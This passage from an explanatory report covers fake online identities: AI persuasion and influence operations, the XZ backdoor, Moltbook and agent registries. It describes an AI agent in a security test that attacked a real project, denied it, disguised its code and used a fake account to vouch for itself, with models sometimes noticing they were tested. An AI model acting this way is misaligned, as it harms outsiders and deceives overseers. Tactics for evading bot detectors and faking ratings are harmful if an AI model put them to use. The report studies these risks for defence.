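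The moderators objected mainly that nobody had asked the members for consent. They also said that the university's ethics commission had approved "values based arguments", and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments but argued that the study was important to society and would have been impossible if they had disclosed their use of AI. The moderators answered that OpenAI had done similar research on a downloaded copy of the forum, without involving unwitting people.

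The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter scrutiny of such studies. But it judged the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", BGR reported, and the company banned all the accounts. The moderators have the better case on consent. The researchers wanted to know how people react to a live commenter, which an offline test can't show, but they could have recruited volunteers and told them some comments might come from AI.

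### Personas that do not resemble one another

The researchers in Zurich ran 34 accounts and checked every comment by hand. Schroeder and colleagues worry about what happens when an operator no longer needs to do this checking. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms.

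Such a swarm would undermine the assumption behind group detection, that accounts run by one operator resemble one another more than they would by chance. A language model can give one persona the long sentences of a retired teacher and another the slang of a student. The personas can post at different hours, disagree about football, and give different reasons for the same political conclusion. A search for copied phrases or synchronised activity may find nothing unusual.

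The size of the platform makes the search even harder. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If a detector wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, it will report about 500,000 false links. The platform therefore has to set a very strict threshold, and the operator only has to vary the accounts enough to stay below it. A bank that searches a long watchlist for a disguised voice has the same problem.

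But an operator can't vary everything, because there is little point in running personas together if they never push the same candidate, product or rumour. Schroeder and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of accounts whose messages gradually converge. However, messages from members of a genuine movement converge too, often in sudden bursts, and an operator could train a swarm to imitate that pattern. Shared devices, payment methods and internet connections may be better evidence, since an operator can't disguise these by changing the personas' writing style.

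*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (August 2026), a review, recommends combining evidence from the account, its content and the wider campaign. It warns that detectors often fail as personas change and that standard tests often overstate how well they work. If a test compares bots that post fifty times a day with randomly chosen people who post twice a week, a detector could score almost perfectly just by counting posts. It could then fail on a platform where many enthusiasts also post fifty times a day. The review therefore recommends testing detectors on very active but honest users.

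Two detectors use more than the text of an account's posts. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) combines the meaning of the posts with patterns in the account's behaviour, and *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) uses the account's past. A long history is harder to produce quickly than a convincing paragraph, but it is not much of an obstacle to someone patient, like the man behind Marsh, who has already spent years paying Marsh's bills on time.

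### How much of this has happened

Schroeder and colleagues say that harms from swarms are possible but depend on how platforms and governments behave. They expect that one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations on a message, and create a false impression that most people agree. They cite evidence for separate parts of this forecast. For example, language models have changed deeply held beliefs in laboratory experiments, and deepfakes appeared in several election campaigns in 2024.

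In one of the best-studied earlier operations, Russia's Internet Research Agency used people to run fake Twitter accounts in 2016. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human operators are expensive and slow, and that AI removes those limits. They may be right, but cheaper writing doesn't by itself bring more readers. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI had not solved the operators' main problem, which was distribution, according to a news report carried by LAist.

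A case in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) has some features of a swarm. The operators invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States, and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They also had it write and polish their work reports, so people were still supervising the operation and accounting for their time. AI agents have become far more capable of long, unsupervised work in 2026, which makes the forecast more plausible than it was in January, but evidence that a swarm can change what a large population believes is still missing.

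### Seven journalists who did not exist

In October 2026 OpenAI described an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to support seven invented journalists, including Ervin B. Hoskins. The company found nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, and most were about the conflict between the United States and Iran.

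The operators wrote primarily for editors. Mina explains that they gave ChatGPT a draft and an outlet's submission guidelines, asked how well the two matched, approved changes, and then requested a covering email. ChatGPT also wrote a professional biography for one of the seven, Michael Harrison, who had profiles on Medium, X and Facebook. An editor who looked him up could find earlier articles, a biography and several profiles that agreed with one another, all from the same source. Each published article made the next pitch more credible, much as each loan strengthens an invented borrower's credit file.

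A Hoskins column reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, through PeaceVoice, which had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher thought the column suited his readers and did not check the author because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception, and it later tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. Those rules might have caught this operation, but they would not stop an invented columnist whose operator wrote well in English.

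Transparency information on Hoskins's social media accounts showed activity from Iran, but his biography described him as an American freelancer. OpenAI had better evidence because it could see the operators preparing their work. An operator who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no such record with an AI company, so the cases that companies report are probably little help in estimating how many operations they miss.

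The same Iranian operators also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rates how far an operation's content spreads on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. It put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). An earlier Iranian operation also drew little attention. In January 2025, its X account followed 895 others but had only 157 followers, and its posts typically received fewer than ten reactions, according to OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus*.

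An account can therefore survive for years because it is convincing, or because hardly anyone has looked at it. Evading detection gives an operator time, but he still has to find and persuade an audience. Readers of the Zurich comments wanted to hear counterarguments, and some changed their minds. Few people saw the Iranian comments, which may have been just as well written.

The articles could reach their publishers' existing audiences. One outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*. Probably far fewer people read the articles. Category 4 likewise means that the operators got into real media, but it doesn't measure whether they changed anyone's views. Mina adds that the arguments in the articles weren't necessarily false. Readers who agreed with a column about the war may have had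 good reasons to, but they were wrong to count it as an American's independent view.

A Russian operation in the same report went further and hired real people. It ran a research organisation in Latin America, apparently through an invented person called Mia Clark. The local staff seem to have done their research in good faith, without knowing who ran the organisation. An editor could have confirmed that each of them existed and had written the work without learning who was responsible for the organisation.

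### Raising the cost

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that any detector will stop swarms completely, so they aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover. They want platforms to monitor continuously for coordinated behaviour and let outsiders audit the results. Users could choose to see warnings on posts that probably come from a swarm, or to hide those posts. Researchers could test detectors on simulated networks full of AI agents before real operators try the same tactics. An international observatory could pool evidence from different platforms, which might expose links that no single company can see.

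Schroeder and colleagues also recommend stronger evidence of where accounts and posts come from, including passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device. Like other strong logins, passkeys would secure the accounts of a swarm's invented people as well as those of real people. Requiring proof that each account belongs to a human addresses the problem more directly, though they say it is not a complete solution, partly because millions of people online lack identification.

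Even a small fee per account may have a large effect. Fake followers once sold for 12 dollars per thousand, or little more than a cent each, so a one-dollar fee per account would have raised the price more than eightyfold. The fee would mainly deter commercial sellers who need very large numbers of accounts. A government could still easily afford a thousand personas. The fee would also exclude some honest people who are poor or cannot pay online.

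### People mistaken for bots

Every detector that flags fake accounts also flags some real people, which can distort estimates of how common bots are. Suppose that 5% of accounts are bots, and that a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of humans. Among 10,000 accounts, it will flag 400 bots and 475 people. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would report that nearly 9% of accounts were bots, even though more than half of those flagged were human. The same problem could also affect older estimates, such as the 2017 estimate that 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots.

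People who behave unusually for honest reasons are most at risk of being mistaken for fake accounts. An activist may post all day during a protest, and a hundred volunteers may share the same appeal within minutes because a charity asked them to. Someone who writes poor English may use AI to take part in a debate. Schroeder and colleagues think such tools could help more people take part in civic life if users disclose them. They also warn that opponents can discredit a real person by calling them a bot, an accusation that becomes more believable as AI improves.

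Pseudonyms need protection too. A dissident who posts under a pen name conceals who she is, but she doesn't necessarily claim to be anyone else. She may even invent a job and a home town to mislead the police, which makes her partly an invented person. A rule that forbids all such details would treat her like Hoskins. A fairer rule would depend on the purpose of the false details. Hoskins's supposed nationality and profession helped persuade editors to publish him, whereas the dissident's invented details may serve only to keep her safe. A newspaper can sometimes resolve this by learning a writer's name and agreeing not to print it, but a platform with a billion users can't build that trust with each of them.

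According to Mina, some of the operations Anthropic described involved people linked to security services using AI to identify the owners of anonymous accounts. Schroeder and colleagues accept that real-name rules can endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, and suggest letting people verify themselves while posting anonymously. They also want platforms to disclose when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. That process must not expose the people it is meant to help. If the only way to appeal is to send in a passport, a wrongly flagged dissident must either lose her account or give her name to a company that her government may be able to pressure.

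## Invented contributors to open-source software: the XZ backdoor and a 2026 AI test

Open-source software projects have long accepted help from people who never give their real names. Anyone can read the code and propose a change, and a maintainer, who looks after the project, decides whether to add it. The maintainer can test a change without knowing who wrote it, but few maintainers have time to examine everything closely. They come to rely on contributors whose earlier changes were good, so someone can build trust in an invented contributor by submitting good changes.

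### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small improvement to the project's mailing list, followed by other useful changes.

The following spring, other people on the list began to press Collin. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" complained that proposed changes were waiting too long. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised and said that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role. In June Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy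 and suggested he hand over the project. By the end of that month, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.

Jia Tan published a first release in March 2023. Eleven months later, version 5.6.0 came out with a hidden backdoor, which was also in the next version, 5.6.1. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let an attacker run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that it ran only commands signed with one particular private key, a form of strong authentication that kept other attackers from using it.

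Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while running speed tests. He noticed that SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and had slowed from 0.3 seconds to 0.8. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first backdoored release. By then the release had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions of Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux.

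### What the signatures proved

Jia Tan had signed both backdoored releases with a private key, much as a state signs the data on a passport chip. To sign a file, a maintainer's computer reduces it to a digest, a short string that changes if even one character of the file changes, and signs the digest. If a criminal had replaced either file on a download server, the signature check would have failed.

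The backdoored files passed the signature check because Jia Tan had added the backdoor before signing them. The signature correctly showed that the holder of Jia Tan's key had approved exactly these files. Logging in to GitHub, which hosted the code, showed only that somebody controlled Jia Tan's account. Neither check could show who was using the name, or whether it was one person or a team.

The checks could not even rule out a thief, because a key makes the same signature whether its owner or a thief uses it. Freund therefore had to judge from the contributor's behaviour. In his message, he considered whether someone had broken into the contributor's computer, but thought this less likely than direct involvement because the account had spent weeks discussing related "fixes" with other developers.

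The signatures did help with the clean-up. Collin announced that he had created every release he had signed, and that Jia Tan had created and signed the two bad ones. Users could therefore tell which maintainer had made each release, even though they still didn't know who Jia Tan was.

The identities of the people who pressed Collin are just as uncertain. Kumar and Ens left almost no other trace online, and their complaints came when they would help Jia Tan. Many investigators suspect that one operator was behind all three names. That seems likely, but impatient users are common on such mailing lists, and joining one takes only an email address. Most of the time zones recorded with Jia Tan's changes suggest East Asia, and a few suggest Eastern Europe. This is weak evidence, because contributors can set the time zone on their own computers.

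Jia Tan's record resembled Daniel Marsh's credit file, in that every useful change was real but none of them showed who had made it.

### An AI agent with two accounts

In July 2026 an AI model invented contributors for a similar purpose, although nobody had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could solve hacking exercises. Each model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. The public doesn't use the models under these conditions.

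AISI ran the exercises 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet across ten runs. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, the agent wrongly concluded that a real open-source project was connected to its exercise and submitted malicious code to it under an invented name. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, examined the code and publicly warned the maintainer (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*). The agent denied the accusation, altered the code to make it look harmless, and used a second invented account to vouch for the first.

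The agent's reasoning leaves little doubt about the purpose of the second account. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report that includes a summary of this reasoning. In the summary, the agent plans to delay the second account's comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification. Investigators of the XZ case have no comparable evidence about Kumar and Ens.

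Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and when two accounts disagreed with him, he began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though the agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment where an outsider tested some of its code. AISI adds that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attempts.

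The agent, which held several accounts, also left instructions for other agents to reuse them. Later agents found and used them, so several agents shared the same account. GitHub's login could have confirmed that each user had the right credentials, but not that it was the same agent as before.

The exercise was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. That probably encouraged the agent to look for one elsewhere. But AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt only partly explains it.

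### A real person mistaken for an invented one

While inventing people itself, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a "persona" that the testers had planted for it to attack. He was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI study, examined how far this mistake explained the attack. The researchers restarted the task from just before the malicious submission, with a simulator in place of the internet. On long tasks, models work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, stating or implying that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the exercise, and that the agent was on the real internet.

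After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. Correcting its answer about whether the maintainer existed therefore did little to change its behavior. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

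Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model directly whether the maintainer was real, and sorted its bad arguments into 15 types. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fake, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 49% it cited the maintainer's openness to contributions, and in 43% the software's low number of downloads. A real hobbyist with a small project would fit this description well. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. The researchers regard this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", but say their evidence about its cause is indirect.

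### Whether newer models do this less

In a broader test, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
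| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

The rate fell sharply in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5, but the newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, so the researchers can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether awareness of testing or improved training explains the change.

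By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model attacked more often than its two predecessors, and that it too created fake identities. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

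Models also held back for different reasons. The newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 more often cited practical obstacles. In one simulated run, Mythos 5 gave up on a plan because it couldn't get a working email account or pass GitHub's test for blocking automated sign-ups. Such obstacles work whatever the model's intentions, but only until a model learns to get past them.

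### Comparing the two operations

Jia Tan's operator took almost 28 months to get from a first contribution to a backdoored release. The main sequence in the AISI incident took about 34.5 hours, according to the timeline Willison describes. The two did different jobs, so the roughly 600-fold difference in time doesn't measure how much faster the AI was. Jia Tan became a trusted maintainer and published the backdoor, while the agent asked a stranger to accept code from an account with no reputation, and he refused.

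AISI's test showed that an agent can quickly run the kind of pressure campaign that Kumar and Ens may have been part of, but not that it can shorten the years of useful work. An operator could have an agent contribute good code for months before doing anything harmful, perhaps in many projects at once, but Mythos 5 did not attempt this.

Both cases involved few invented people. The agent used two GitHub accounts in the public argument and other invented names in emails. Jia Tan had at least two supporters who may have been run by the same operator. Neither case shows what hundreds of personas could do. The cost is even less certain, because nobody has established who paid for the XZ operation or how many people worked on it.

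Somebody planned the XZ operation, whereas AISI had only asked its agent to solve an exercise. This difference may matter more than speed, because an organisation may find that its software has invented people although nobody there decided to deceive anyone.

### Which question each remedy answers

Four common proposals for protecting open-source projects do different things.

| Remedy | Same party as before? | Does the person exist? | How many identities? | Who answers? |
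|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Real names backed by documents | No | Usually | Only with a search for duplicates | Partly |
| Review by several people | No | No | No | No |
| Reproducible builds | No | No | No | No |

Two-factor login is worth requiring because it makes honest maintainers' accounts harder to steal. GitHub began requiring it for code contributors in 2023, so Jia Tan's account probably had it when the backdoor went out. It would have helped protect that account from theft, but it doesn't check whether the account holder is a real person.

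A real-name rule does little if nobody checks the name, since "Jia Tan" already looked like a real name. Checking documents would make deception harder, but the invented job applicants described earlier show that forged and borrowed documents often pass. If a government was behind Jia Tan, as many suspect, it could have issued a genuine passport in a false name and confirmed it to anyone who asked. Document checks might still deter less capable attackers and give the police somebody to question, but volunteers like Collin would have to collect strangers' passports and keep them safe.

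The other two remedies check the work rather than who did it, so they can help even when all four questions are unanswered. Freund found the backdoor by investigating a slow login, without needing to know who had written the code. Demir was nearly misled by counting opinions, but he reached the right answer by running the program.

Review by several people, however, does depend on the number of identities. If a project accepts any change that two users approve, one party with two accounts can approve its own work. The project could count only reviewers it has known for years, but Jia Tan would have qualified by 2024. Reviewers are more useful if they have to explain what they tested, so that someone else can repeat the tests. They should also look at earlier versions of a proposed change, because the agent in the AISI test rewrote its code after Demir's warning.

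Reproducible builds address a narrower problem. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into a program that computers can run but people can't easily inspect. A build is reproducible if everyone who converts the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical program. If a published program differs from the one independent builders get, somebody may have tampered with it.

This might not have exposed the XZ backdoor. A necessary part of it was in the release files that Jia Tan had packaged, but not in the project's public code repository. Two people who built the program from the same release file could have got identical copies, both with the backdoor. Even if they had compared the release file with the repository, the difference might not have alarmed them, because packaging normally adds some automatically generated files. The rest of the backdoor was in the repository,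 disguised as test data that few people would have thought to examine.

### Why let people use pen names

Open-source contributors, like dissidents and whistleblowers, may have honest reasons to hide their names. One may have a stalker or an employer who dislikes outside projects. A woman may be tired of strangers judging her by her name before they read her code. Projects that exclude these people lose their work, and small projects like XZ Utils are already short of help.

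A project can still learn from a contributor's past conduct if the contributor keeps the same pen name. Since 2023 the rules for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have asked contributors for a "known identity" instead of a real name. With that, the project can tell whether the same party has returned, which may be enough for most proposed changes as long as somebody reads the code.

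Publishing a release is riskier than proposing a change, because thousands of computers may install the release without anyone checking it again. A project could let pseudonymous contributors propose changes but have an independent system build every release directly from the public repository. It could apply the same rule to maintainers whose names it knows, since they can also turn dishonest or lose their keys. Jia Tan would then have had to put the missing part of the backdoor in the repository, where others would have been more likely to notice it. A project with only one exhausted maintainer would still need someone to review the code in the repository.

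## Moltbook and open agent registries: when a new identity is free

In one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Mythos 5 gave up on a plan partly because it could not pass GitHub's test for blocking automated sign-ups. A website for AI agents can't use such a test, because its legitimate users are all automated. Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in late January 2026, let people register as many agents as they liked.

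Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote, and popular agents build up a score called karma, while people are only meant to watch. According to Okta's *Agents run amok*, Moltbook gave each new agent an API key, a secret string that lets a program use an account, and the agent could then start posting.

A person could claim an agent with a token from Moltbook, which recorded the owner's email address and X account. But X accounts are easy to invent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) counted 18,651 X accounts that owned agents. About 31% had no followers, and another 7% had names in a pattern typical of automated account creation. Some real people have no followers either, so these figures don't measure how many owners were fake, but they do suggest that the ownership check was easy to pass.

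### Eighty-eight agents per owner

At the end of January, the security company Wiz found a way into Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a short program could have created millions.

Wiz also found that a person could post as an invented "agent" by sending an ordinary web request, and that Moltbook had no way to tell whether a post came from a person or an agent. Moltbook's most famous post, in which an agent seemed to urge others to develop a secret language, was a human hoax, according to the news site Yellow.

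Even a real agent on Moltbook depends heavily on its owner. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that define an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some leave the agent more freedom than others. It also describes people who bypassed Moltbook's checks on agents to post large amounts of spam and hidden instructions for other agents.

The average of 88 agents per owner doesn't show how many a typical owner had. If 16,000 owners had one agent each, the other 1,000 would have had nearly 1,500 each. There may also be fewer people than owners, since one person can have several X accounts.

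Other evidence suggests that some owners ran large groups of agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* examined the names of 22,020 agents and found that 31% belonged to groups of three or more with the same basic name, such as MoltBot_1 and MoltBot_2. The largest group had 167 agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found one command for creating a cryptocurrency token posted 2,411 times under 136 names. Both patterns could also arise among agents with different owners, since many people might independently name an agent "Gpt", and anyone issuing that command would have to write it the same way.

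A company may have an honest reason to own many agents, such as wanting a separate one for each task. Owning many becomes a problem when other users count each agent as an independent opinion. Twelve owners with 88 agents each could then outvote 1,000 owners with one agent each.

### Stolen agents and new agents

Wiz got into the database with a key it found in the website's public code. Such a key is normally safe to publish if the database restricts what its holder can do, but Moltbook had not set up those restrictions, so anyone could read every agent's API key and post as that agent. This put existing agents and their owners at risk of impersonation.

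Wiz first contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last hole a little over three hours later. Yellow reports that Moltbook's founder also reset all the API keys, which locked out anyone who had copied the old ones.

These repairs did not limit new registrations. Someone who had registered 1,000 agents still had them, and the new keys protected those agents from theft, just as Daniel Marsh's strong login protects his account. Wiz treats rate limits and identity verification as a separate lesson from the database error.

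In March 2026 Meta agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* reports that a Meta executive told colleagues Moltbook had established "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Evidence from Moltbook's first weeks suggests this was more a goal than an account of how the registry worked, since an X account with no followers only weakly links an agent to a person.

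### Why strangers can't prove they are distinct

Douceur named the attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and showed why it is so hard to prevent. He imagined a system whose members know one another only through messages. A member can create a cryptographic key and use it as a name. Nobody else can forge that name, so other members can recognise its holder later. But one computer can easily create a thousand keys. Without a trusted authority to vouch for them, two members can prove they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone.

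That task might be a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. The system sends each newcomer a random number. The newcomer must find other numbers that, when combined with it and scrambled by a standard function, give a result ending in a set number of zeros. In practice, the newcomer has to guess, and each additional zero doubles the average number of guesses. The system can check an answer in one step.

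The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest computer that the system wants to admit. A party with *r* times that computer's power can solve about *r* puzzles in the time that computer takes to solve one, and so present about *r* identities. A cluster of servers 1,000 times as powerful could pose as about 1,000 members. A harder puzzle would not change this ratio, but it would shut out the weakest honest computers.

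Even this limit holds only if the system tests everyone at once. If newcomers can arrive at different times, the weakest computer can solve one puzzle, register, and start on the next. At ten seconds per puzzle, it could create 8,640 identities a day.

The system could instead accept newcomers if existing members vouch for them. But if a newcomer needs only three members to vouch for it, anyone who gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others without solving another puzzle.

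Douceur concludes that large systems can't realistically meet the conditions needed to prevent the attack, which include giving all members nearly equal resources and testing them all at the same time. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only a trusted authority could eliminate the attack, and it would have to ensure that each party gets exactly one identity. Douceur does not explain how an authority could do this. Some systems already rely on an authority implicitly. For example, a website that allows one account per internet address depends on the organisations that allocate those addresses.

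Douceur's result is about what an attacker can do. Someone able to create 1,000 identities may still have no reason to, or may lack the patience to run them. Douceur quotes a remark that people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". AI agents weaken that limit, because an operator can pay for computing instead of spending their own time.

### What renaming does to trust

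A new name also lets a cheat escape a bad reputation. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to gain sympathy in an online support group. After the members found out, she appeared in other groups with new stories. A group for parents of premature babies had a similar experience and began checking that its members were such parents. Some honest newcomers disliked the suspicion.

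Friedman and Resnick study the problem with a simple game. In each round, the system pairs players at random, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, he gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can see what a player has done under his current name, but not under earlier ones.

If names are permanent, players can trust newcomers and punish cheats, so honest players get 1 point per round. A player who can change names for free can cheat for 2 points, then cheat another trusting partner in the next round under a new name. Charging for each new name reduces his profit. The table leaves out the cost of a player's first name, which honest players and cheats both pay.

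| Price of a new name | Honest player's points per round | Points per round from cheating and renaming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Cheating brings 1 extra point per round, so players benefit from it unless a new name costs more than 1 point. The price has to be a little higher if players sometimes leave the game, because a cheat who leaves doesn't need another name. With a one-in-ten chance of leaving after each round, the price must exceed about 1.11 points.

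If names are free, established players can make newcomers "pay their dues" by treating them badly at first. Suppose they cheat each newcomer in his first round, and he has to accept this to be trusted. If he then stays honest, he gets −1 + 9 = 8 points over ten rounds, not counting anything he later takes from newcomers. If he instead cheats in the second round, renames himself and starts again, he gets −1 + 2 = 1 point every two rounds, or 5 points over ten.

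Honesty again scores higher than cheating, but the honest newcomer gets 8 points instead of the 10 he would get if everyone trusted him. His first partner gains 1 point by cheating him, so the two together are 1 point worse off. Friedman and Resnick prove that when names are free and players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than this one. For example, if everyone trusted newcomers until somebody cheated and then stopped cooperating for good, a single mistyped key would end all cooperation.

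### ERC-8004, a public register of agents

Agents that buy and sell things have to decide which strangers to trust with money. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard meant to help them. It proposes three registries that use blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly so that no single company controls the records. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry records customers' feedback. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as rerunning a job to see whether the result was right.

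The identity and reputation registries went live on 29 January 2026 on Ethereum, the blockchain the standard was written for. Anyone who pays the network's transaction fee can register an agent, and no authority limits how many agents one party may have. A draft on Ethereum's website states that "Sybil attacks are still possible, inflating the reputation of fake agents".

In that draft, an agent had to give a customer signed permission before the customer could rate it. This would have stopped strangers from ruining a rival's score, but an agent's owner could still have given permission to invented customers. The live version accepts ratings from any blockchain account except those of the agent's owner and operators. Xiong, Li and colleagues point out in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) that an owner can get round this rule by opening another account.

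Xiong and colleagues examined the registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents but no working validation registry. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. Many of the others were placeholders, which people may create for honest reasons, such as reserving an identity for later. A large batch of registrations doesn't prove deception either. For example, an account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed on 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

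The feedback was more suspicious. The researchers traced who first funded each reviewer's account and flagged groups of reviewers with the same funder. They then removed all the flagged reviewers' ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
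| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Shared funding doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, since unrelated people might get their first money from the same exchange. But the largest groups also rated long lists of agents with the same few scores and labels, which looks automated. A careful operator could avoid detection by funding each account separately, so the figures could be too low as well as too high.

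Among agents that still had feedback after the flagged ratings were removed, those ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some operators may have been filling the registry with automated ratings instead of promoting particular agents. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of all ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task as evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent.

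An agent's reputation on one blockchain also doesn't carry over to another. The developer who wrote *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* has an agent on three blockchains, with three identities and three scores, and nothing on any of the blockchains proves that these belong to the same agent. This is inconvenient for him, but it would help a dishonest agent leave a bad score behind.

### How one rating can change an average

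The registry can average an agent's ratings from whichever reviewers a user selects, but it doesn't assign an official score. It also doesn't require ratings to stay between 0 and 100, so an attacker can move the average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target *t* by adding one rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. If an agent has nine ratings that average 60, one rating of 10 × 90 − 9 × 60 = 360 raises its average to 90.

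Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this trick, but an attacker could still add more ratings. Raising the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *t* takes *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) ratings of 100, or 9 × 30/10 = 27 in this example. They would cost about seven cents at the median price on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that manipulation is even easier. For the median agent on each blockchain, one more top rating is enough to reach an average of 90.

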